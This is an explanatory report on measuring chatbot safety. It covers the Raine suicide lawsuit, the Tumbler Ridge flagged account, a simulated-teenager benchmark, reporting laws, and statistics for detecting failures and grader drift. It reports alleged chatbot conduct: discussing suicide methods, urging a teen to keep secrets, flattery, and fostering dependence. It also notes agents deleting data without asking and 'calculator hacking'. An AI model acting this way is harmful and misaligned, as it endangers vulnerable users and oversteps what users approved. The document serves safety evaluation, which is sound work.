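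Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death, and in August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

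The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's detectors flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

No court has confirmed these figures. The complaint presents them as a record that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but it also cites scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can run on any text. Such a score is the detector's rating of a message and does not show which alerts, if any, reached OpenAI's staff in 2025.

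On his last night, Adam uploaded a photograph of a noose, which the detector scored 0% for self-harm, according to the complaint. If so, it missed the most urgent signal after months of flagged text, perhaps because it scored the image without the surrounding conversation.

The rise in flags is harder to interpret because Adam's use also grew, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, according to estimates in the complaint. Flags and use grew by roughly the same factor, so the share of his messages that raised a flag may hardly have changed. A system that tracked only this share might have missed the steep increase that a count of flags per user would have shown.

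The Raines also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a written rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to make users feel heard and never leave the conversation. They allege that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. If so, a reviewer who graded replies against OpenAI's own rules might have passed some that an outsider would call dangerous.

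The complaint compares two of GPT-4o's scores on requests for self-harm instructions, 100% with single prompts and 73.5% in conversations with several messages. The lower score probably comes from the hard cases in Production Benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. It still supports the family's argument that perfect scores on single prompts gave false reassurance.

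In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said in the filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it people ignored his cries for help (Claims Journal, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

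Both sides' counts could be accurate. ChatGPT may have recommended help more than 100 times and still given dangerous answers in between, which would fit OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The transcripts are better evidence than either count, because a reader can check what ChatGPT wrote after each warning sign.

*Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which one judge in San Francisco now handles together. The judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December. The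 lawsuits were still pending, and a central question was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees then reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Canadian police say that in February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban later that month.

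OpenAI confirmed this account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had considered a referral but had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules then required.

This case would count as a success in a test of OpenAI's detector, because the system flagged a dangerous user and the reviewers agreed that she had broken the rules. OpenAI then had to decide what to do, and precision and recall do not measure the quality of that decision. The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed.

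OpenAI had changed its referral criteria some months before the letter. Under the old criteria, reviewers could miss a danger because the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The new criteria allow a referral without these details, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the account to police if the company discovered it today. She also promises direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic reviews of the thresholds for detecting violence.

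A looser rule also leads to more mistaken referrals. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 50 accounts, including one of the five, while a looser rule might refer 1,000, including four. Under the looser rule, police get a chance to prevent three more attacks, but the company also reports 947 more people who would have hurt nobody. O'Leary gives no referral figures under either set of criteria, so readers can't tell how OpenAI has balanced these risks.

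OpenAI treated self-harm differently and, as of August 2025, did not refer such conversations to the police, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). It has since introduced alerts to parents and trusted contacts. They may be better placed to help than the police, and they learn less about the conversation.

A company that detects a danger may also take on more legal risk. In a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make about an account that a dozen employees had reviewed. Companies could therefore have a reason to review accounts less closely, unless the law requires such reviews.

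### Tests with simulated teenagers

Outsiders can test a chatbot before anyone is hurt. *SAFE-Teen*, published in November 2026, covers 18 chatbots and 32,555 simulated conversations. Its researchers came from Stanford University and Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Twelve clinicians helped design the study and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, which the team expanded into 983 versions.

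A simulated user plays the teenager. When the chatbot refuses a request, the software copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reply. The teenager accepts the refusal in one copy, rewords the request in another, and uses emotional pressure in a third. The copies are identical up to that point, so a consistent difference between them across many scenarios must come from the teenager's reply. The software makes similar copies when the chatbot offers outside help or asks about something the teenager has not yet revealed.

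A second model then graded the conversations against 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot responded to an indirect sign of suicide risk and whether it encouraged emotional dependence. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once without added instructions and once with a system prompt that gave the user's age range and asked the chatbot to put safety first.

The overall failure rate was 43.3% without this prompt and 24.9% with it. Without the prompt, rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers counted a criterion as failed in a scenario if the chatbot failed it in any version, and scenarios had about nine versions on average, so 43.3% is not the share of conversations in which chatbots failed. A chatbot with an independent 5% chance of failing in each of nine versions would fail in at least one of them 37% of the time. The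 researchers reported separate results for teenagers who accepted help and those who declined it, and the failure rates without the prompt were 19.9% and 23.7%, respectively.

The comparisons between matched copies are more informative. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rates rose when the teenager pushed back on a limit.

| Failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
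| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnosing a mental health condition | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Giving advice on medication | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnosing a medical condition | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Without the prompt, the first three rises affected more than 80% of the chatbots. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed them. The prompt helped much less with mental health diagnoses than with substance misuse.

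The prompt reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but 67% of replies met the criterion only in part, up from 42% without the prompt. About 18% fully met it, up from about 4%. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. An instruction not to encourage dependence evidently works better than a general request to notice danger.

Nine of the chatbots saved their reasoning, so the researchers could check whether a chatbot that noticed a risk also planned to act on it. When the reasoning didn't mention the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't plan everything the criterion required, 58% failed. When the plan was complete, 14% failed. In some cases the chatbot recognised the risk and deliberately left out a step, nearly always because the teenager had refused help. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference in failure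 rates may arise because risks that are easy to notice are also easier to handle.

The grader is a possible weakness. It agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of the judgments they both made, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied. The researchers could compare only 58 judgments about the quality of a reply, and agreement on those was 0.66 on a coefficient similar to kappa.

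*SAFE-Teen* also tested the models through their developer interfaces, which lack the consumer apps' detectors, banners and age checks. Common Sense Media's results describe the product better because its testers saw the crisis resources that a real Claude user would see. But those results are weaker evidence about indirect signals, where *SAFE-Teen* found some of the most persistent problems. Neither test shows how Claude's app handles a teenager who only hints at suicide.

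Without production traffic, testers also don't know how common each situation is. Suppose a chatbot diagnoses a mental health condition in 20% of conversations where the teenager accepts its limit and in 32% where the teenager pushes back. The overall rate is 20.6% if 5% of teenagers push back and 26% if half do. *SAFE-Teen* can estimate the 12-point difference, but testers need real conversations to find out how many teenagers push back. The public WildChat conversations are mostly too short to help.

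The simulations also end after 20 exchanges and involve no real people, so they can't show whether a teenager called the helpline or how months of daily use would affect a friendship. But they tested 18 chatbots on the same scenarios with the same grader, which allows a comparison that companies' own reports do not offer.

### What companies must report

Laws can give officials information that families and testers cannot get. The next table covers two California laws, SB 243 on companion chatbots and SB 53 on the most powerful models, and the two relevant parts of the EU's AI Act.

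| Rule | What the company reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Number of referrals to crisis services in the previous year, and its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year from 1 July 2027 |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery, since 1 January 2026; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
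| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | Usually within 15 days, or 10 after a death, once the rules apply |

SB 243 probably covers ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The exceptions include bots that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service. Many people use a general assistant as a companion, and its memory can connect one conversation with the next, though a company could argue that it is not a companion.

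Since January 2026, companies covered by SB 243 have had to maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Their annual count of referrals to crisis services will be a poor measure of whether the procedure works. It could rise because more users are in crisis, the detector has become more sensitive or the product has more users. If ChatGPT had referred a teenager to crisis services 100 times before the teenager died, the report required by this law would include the referrals but not the death.

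SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it does not cover most harm from chatbot conversations. Its critical safety incidents include injury from stolen model weights, a loss of control that causes injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Neither Adam Raine's death nor the Tumbler Ridge attack appears to meet this definition.

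The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including those that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or to serious harm to their health. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a ten-day deadline for a first report after a death. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's reporting requirement since August 2026.

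The company still has to judge whether its model contributed to the death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and a company that took the same view of a death in the EU might not report it. Officials would then have to learn of it from the family or the press.

The EU's stricter rules for high-risk AI systems require providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, which is similar to the review cycle that chatbot companies follow voluntarily. These rules cover uses such as hiring, education and some medical devices, and do not normally apply to a general chatbot. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

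The US Federal Trade Commission used a different power in September 2025, one that lets it demand internal information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies test for and monitor harm to children before and after release. The inquiry covers ordinary chatbots as well as dedicated companions. But it was a single request, and it created no continuing duty to report incidents.

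### What incident databases count

Incident databases record harms that have become public. The AI Incident Database groups news articles and other documents, which it calls reports, under the event they describe. Adam Raine's death is one incident, apparently with six reports, including the statement OpenAI published to defend itself against the lawsuit. The database also includes the letter OpenAI sent to the Canadian government after the Tumbler Ridge attack. The number of reports therefore depends largely on how much people wrote about an event.

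Counting incidents avoids that duplication, but the count still depends on how much attention harms receive, much as the number of user reports depends on how many people notice a failure and report it. If journalists covered 5 of 100 serious harms in one year and 20 of 100 in the next, after a prominent lawsuit, the number of incidents in the database would quadruple although the number of harms had not changed.

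Lawsuit counts have a similar problem. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) notes that in February 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they planned to file a number of new cases. Some of the later growth in cases therefore reflects how lawyers found and organised clients. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. One database might record these suits as eight events and another as one.

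The date of a news report can also be misleading, because the report may appear months after the conversations it describes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026 after conversations in which, his family alleges, ChatGPT romanticised death. His family waited three months for information from the investigators who had his devices. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported his death in December. Anyone using such cases to compare versions of a chatbot would need to know when the conversations took place and which model wrote the replies, details that news stories often leave out.

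Even a complete list of deaths would not show how many a chatbot had contributed to. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week in February 2026. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 80,000 people in a group of this size would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT affected none of them. Some would have discussed their feelings with it, and investigators would need to read those conversations to judge whether the replies had made matters worse.

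Incident records are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a company has not tested for. A safety team that read the Raine complaint could check whether its detector still gives a low score to a photograph of a noose when the preceding messages mention suicide. The team would not need to know how many other users had sent such a photograph.

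## Judging whether safety has improved

A safety team that repairs a detector after reading a complaint still has to find out whether the repair made users safer. OpenAI published an unusually detailed attempt to do this for its 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It measured the change in three ways and got a different result from each.

### The October 2025 update to GPT-5

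OpenAI describes a five-step process in which staff define the possible harms, begin to measure them, check their definitions with outside experts, retrain the model and change the product, and then measure again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from a network of nearly 300 clinicians, who between them have practised in 60 countries, helped. Some wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health, while others analysed or rated different models' replies.

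OpenAI retrained GPT-5 to recognise distress, calm the conversation and suggest professional help where appropriate. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Someone who had chosen an older model and mentioned suicidal thoughts could therefore get a reply from a different model.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies, production traffic | Fall in undesired replies, expert ratings | Replies that met the standard, automated test | Fall in failures, automated test |
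|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% | 94% |

The last column follows from the one before it. For mental health, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 73% to 8%, a relative reduction of (73 − 8) ÷ 73, or 89%.

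The experts compared the October version with GPT-4o, while the production figures and the automated tests compare it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. The different baselines can't explain the whole gap between the results. If all three measures had used the same conversations and the same standard, the August version would have had to fail about five and a half times as often as GPT-4o on mental health to produce these results. Differences in the conversations and the graders probably account for much of the gap.

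Each automated test contains more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to provoke bad replies. A test built from the failures of existing models favours a new model. Production traffic includes milder conversations, where the old model may already have done well, leaving less room for improvement.

Grading errors can also make an improvement look smaller. Suppose a model's true failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the grader catches every failure but also marks 5% of good replies as failures. The measured rate falls from 14.5% to about 6%, so a 90% reduction looks like a 59% reduction. Disagreement among clinicians, which occurs about a quarter of the time, could have a similar effect on the expert figures.

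Even the automated results for self-harm differ. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on one self-harm test set and from 80.5% to 89.0% on another, so failures fell by 47% and 44% respectively. The announcement published the same day implies a 61% drop.

The production figures come closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI gave neither the starting rates nor a margin of error. It attributes the fall in the self-harm figure to both the new model and additional safeguards. The expert figures depend less on OpenAI's own graders, but they come from small samples. If half of the 677 replies came from each model and experts disliked 40% of GPT-4o's, the measured fall of 39% could plausibly reflect a true fall of about 23% to 51%.

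All the measures show improvement in all three areas, so the October version very probably responded better. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many bad replies the update prevented.

### Eight metrics for a review

A company needs several metrics because any one of them can improve while users fare worse.

| Metric | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per conversation | Conversations with a failure ÷ all conversations | Falls if people add many harmless chats |
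| Failures per user | Users who met a failure ÷ all active users | Ignores repeated harm to the same person |
| Severity-weighted rate | Sum of (failures × weight) ÷ all conversations | Depends on weights that somebody has to choose |
| Detector recall | Failures the detector flagged ÷ all failures | The total number of failures is itself an estimate |
| Over-blocking rate | Harmless conversations blocked or escalated ÷ all harmless conversations | Treats a needless banner like a needless call to a relative |
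| Time to detect | Date of discovery − date of first failure | Leaves out failures that nobody has discovered |
| Time to fix | Date the repair works for users − date of discovery | Rewards quick, partial repairs |
| Recurrence | Repaired failures that return within a year ÷ all repaired failures | Depends on what staff count as the same failure |

A company that publishes only its failure rate per conversation could announce an improvement in a month when more people came to harm. Suppose 100,000 people have a million conversations in a month, and 100 of those conversations, involving 50 people, contain one failure each. The next month the same 100,000 people have two million conversations, and 140 of those, involving 90 people, contain one failure each. The failure rate per conversation falls by 30%, from 10 to 7 per 100,000, while the share of users affected rises by 80%, from 50 to 90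 per 100,000.

The choice of weights can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose two versions have equal traffic, and the old one has 80 mild failures and 2 critical ones, while the new one has 40 mild and 4 critical. If a critical failure counts as much as 10 mild ones, the weighted total falls from 100 to 80. If it counts as much as 50, the total rises from 180 to 240. Reviewers should agree on the weights before they see the results, and publish the unweighted counts as well.

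Severity levels may change. OpenAI rates misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI warns that these levels are not directly comparable with those in its earlier system cards.

To measure time to detect, a company has to decide what counts as discovery. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. A detector may flag a conversation months before anyone reads it, so a company that records only the date of the flag would miss most of the delay. If the company records a date for each stage, it can see which stages took longest.

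Detection time depends heavily on the starting date. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but about a month if measured from the late March update, whose flattery was milder. Average detection time can also rise because reviewers are doing better. If they find a two-year-old failure that everyone had missed, it raises the average for that month.

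Whether a failure counts as recurring depends on how broadly staff define it. If the chatbot starts detecting a rising dose of anxiety tablets but misses a rising dose of painkillers, staff could record a returning failure or a new one. Counting both as the same failure is more useful because it tests whether the repair addressed the cause. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks that worked in earlier testing.

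### How much traffic a comparison needs

Rare failures require large samples. Suppose a company starts from the 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, and wants to know whether a new version has halved that rate to 4.3. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the test's power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of turns it needs from each version is approximately:

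n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 0.000086 and 0.000043, the result is about 550,000 turns per version. The company would expect about 47 failures from the old version and 24 from the new one.

| True reduction | Failures expected from the old version | Turns needed per version |
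|---|---|---|
| 20% | 353 | 4.1 million |
| 50% | 47 | 550,000 |
| 80% | 15 | 170,000 |

The middle column stays the same however rare the failure is. A company that wants to detect a halving of the failure rate needs enough turns from the old version to include about 47 failures. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 turns, that means 4.7 million turns per version.

These figures assume that the turns are independent. If the company takes five turns from each conversation and failures cluster in certain conversations, it might need 40% more turns, or about 770,000. Sampling one turn per conversation avoids this problem.

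A detector can reduce the grading work. If it selects 1% of the traffic and that 1% contains nearly all the failures, the company has to grade only about 5,500 turns per version. The detector still has to scan about 550,000 turns, and the comparison leaves out every failure the detector misses.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. Williams and colleagues measured a rise in emotional dependence between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that corresponds to about 25 failures in 200,000 conversations with the older model and 225 in 700,000 with the newer one. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. The smaller rise in replies that reinforced delusions corresponds to about 7 and 36 failures in the same two sets of conversations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

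If a sample of n turns contains no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also gives the limit for the 600 Ash conversations that psychologists read. The rule holds because the chance of seeing no failures at a true rate p is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

After 10,000 turns without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000, more than three times the old rate in the example. The old version would get through 10,000 turns without a failure about 42% of the time. To show that the rate is below 4.3 per 100,000, the company would need about 70,000 turns with no failures. If the grader catches only 60% of failures and finds none in n turns, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to 5/n, and the company would need about 116,000 turns.

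The rule accounts only for random sampling error. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it replayed conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. But an earlier replay had underestimated the rate of the same behaviour about 21-fold, and a larger sample would not correct that kind of error.

### Separating a safer model from a changed measurement

A failure rate can fall because users changed, because the company changed its definitions, or because the grader became more lenient. Suppose a chatbot fails in 50 of every 100,000 emotional conversations and 1 of every 100,000 others. If emotional conversations drop from 10% of the traffic to 5%, the overall rate falls from 5.9 to about 3.5 per 100,000, even though the chatbot fails as often as before in each kind of conversation. To correct for this, the company can calculate both months' rates using the same mix of conversations, or test the old and new models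 on the same conversations.

Changing a definition can also lower the failure rate, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. For example, reviewers might find 100 failures in 1,000 conversations about serious distress. If the company then broadens its taxonomy to include milder distress, they might find 130 failures in 4,000 conversations, and the failure rate would drop from 10% to about 3%. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" into one test. It reran its older models on the merged test, which keeps the comparison between older and newer models fair.

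Changes in the grader are harder to notice because the grader still returns scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three language models gave the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. In a selection of the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed.

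Zhang and Yang recommend that the company recalibrate if every score has shifted by a similar amount, score the old items again if their ranking has changed, and not use the grader if it no longer distinguishes good from bad. They estimate that about 200 test scores are enough to tell which problem has occurred. Their items were proposals, so a grader of conversations about suicide might need more.

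*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that switching a grader to a newer version of the same model moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Repeated scoring of the same 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts. Averaging several scores for one essay made the result more stable but no more accurate.

When the grader has changed between two periods, the most direct way to compare them is to regrade traffic from both with one frozen grader. Suppose the old grader found 100 failures per 100,000 turns in August and a new grader finds 50 in October, so the company reports a 50% improvement. If the new grader finds 70 when it is run on the August traffic, the failure rate fell from 70 to 50, an improvement of 29%. The other 30 failures in the reported drop came from changing the grader.

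Comparing two versions with the same frozen grader works only if the company has kept the old conversations and can still run the grader. One model in the essay study became unavailable partway through, when its provider restricted access. A frozen grader also keeps making the same mistakes, so people still need to check a sample of its labels for both versions.

A company can keep a fixed comparison sample too. What a change in the score means depends on what the company holds constant:

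| Held constant | Changed | A lasting difference comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and replies | Grader | The grader |
| Conversations and grader | Model that writes the replies | The model |
| Model and grader | Conversations | The users |

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a monitoring system that regularly has the current grader rescore a fixed set of answers with fixed human labels. Changes to the product cannot affect these answers, so a growing gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader. When Li switched the grader to a different version of Gemini, the system identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter grading prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. In the other ten, it had not detected the grader's change soon enough, so the fixed set has to be scored often.

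Li also found that when quality fell slightly in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, while one that tracked each topic did. A safety team should therefore not expect a single score for the whole chatbot to reveal a problem with how it handles self-harm.

### Control charts

A team that looks at its failure rate every week will sometimes see it fall by chance. Control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s, show how large a change has to be before it deserves attention. Each chart has a centre line at the usual rate and limits three standard deviations above and below it.

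For rare failures, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root. If the usual rate is 8.6 per 100,000 and the company grades 500,000 turns a week, it expects 43 failures with a standard deviation of about 6.6. The limits are about 23 and 63. If an update halves the rate, the count will fall below the lower limit in about two-thirds of weeks, so the team will probably notice within two weeks. With 50,000 turns a week, it expects only 4.3 failures and the lower limit is below zero, so even a week with no failures would be within the limits.

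The limits are this wide because frequent checks make false alarms likely. Li simulated a common practice in which a team tests for a change at the 5% level every time a new result arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed. A control chart with the usual limits gives a false alarm about once in 370 points. A company that tracks 20 kinds of failure weekly should still expect a false alarm about every 18 weeks.

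Li's system uses a method that allows constant checking. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the grader has changed. If the grader has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long the gambler plays. Setting the alarm at 20 dollars therefore keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm to at most 5%.

The weekly swings that Williams and colleagues measured under a single model suggest that real traffic also varies more than these simple limits allow. If the weekly count varies twice as much as chance alone predicts, the limits in the example widen to about 4 and 82, and one week's count will rarely be enough to detect a halving.

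The team can then look for runs of eight weeks in a row on the same side of the centre line. If the rate has not changed, the chance that any particular eight consecutive weeks form such a run is about 1 in 128. This rule can detect smaller changes but takes two months. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting a real change quickly.

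A chart shows when the rate changed, but the team still has to find out why. The model, the users, the search tools and the rules about refusals may all have changed in the same week. The cause is easier to find if the team marks each update on the chart and, underneath, plots the grader's results on the fixed sample.

### When a metric becomes a target

A metric may stop being useful once staff or a training system try to improve the score, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose the company scores replies about medicines by whether they suggest speaking to a doctor. Training could teach the chatbot to end every such reply with "please consult your doctor". The score would reach 100%, but users would learn to skip that sentence.

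Length has caused a similar problem in HealthBench, an OpenAI test that awards points when replies to health questions meet certain criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that longer replies have more chances to earn points. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5 (64.2 to 63.1), but its replies were about 45% longer. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 (50.9 to 57.7).

Staff can distort metrics too. If managers reward a short time to fix, engineers may add a line to the system prompt and close the case. If managers reward only a low failure rate, engineers can make the model refuse more often. OpenAI guards against this by also measuring refusals of legitimate requests.

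It also helps to check measures that nobody was trying to improve. In the October 2025 update, most scores for disallowed content rose, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%, a difference probably too large to be chance. These setbacks are small compared with the reported gains on mental health, and OpenAI published them together.

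Zhang and Yang found no moderate or large distortion from optimising against a grader over six rounds of revision, but reinforcement learning repeats the process far more often. A company can use one grader for training and judge whether the model has improved with a different grader and a fresh sample that people read. Training then cannot directly fit the model to the second grader's weaknesses.

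### Good replies and better outcomes

All the metrics so far concern the chatbot and the company's safeguards. A reply can meet every criterion and still not help, for example if the user never rings the helpline it suggests. OpenAI's October results cover only replies, so they do not show whether anyone slept better, called a doctor or relied less on ChatGPT.

Few studies of such outcomes separate cause from effect. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents research with MIT that included a randomised trial comparing different ways of using the chatbot, such as text and voice. As *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out, the trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

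In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

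About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some who stopped using it said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. A reviewer could have read all their earlier conversations without finding anything wrong. If the result is right, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier even when its replies are accurate, polite and safe.

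The effect is small, and participants reported their own loneliness while knowing which group they were in. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so they may have been less attached to it than other users. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 responded. The finding should be replicated before anyone bases a safety metric on it.

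In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people who, for three weeks, either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or used none. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the flattering one found their conversations more helpful but were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people, so a count of social contacts would not have shown the change.

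In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Users can therefore prefer a chatbot that leads to worse outcomes for them, as they did in the shorter experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Comparing the flattering chatbot with the neutral one shows what a company might gain by reducing flattery, which makes this study more useful for judging an update than a comparison with no chatbot.

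Longer studies have weaker controls. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. The study didn't assign people to use the chatbot, so unhappiness may have led them to rely on it, rather than the reverse. The researchers corrected statistically for dropouts, but nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out.

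Chatbots made for mental health have had better results. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 students to a conversational AI programme, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety and well-being improved more in the AI group than in either of the other groups, and the difference remained three months later. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over the semester both in students who used a well-being app called Flourish and in those who didn't, but it fell faster in those who did. Without the control group, the whole decline would have appeared to be the app's effect.

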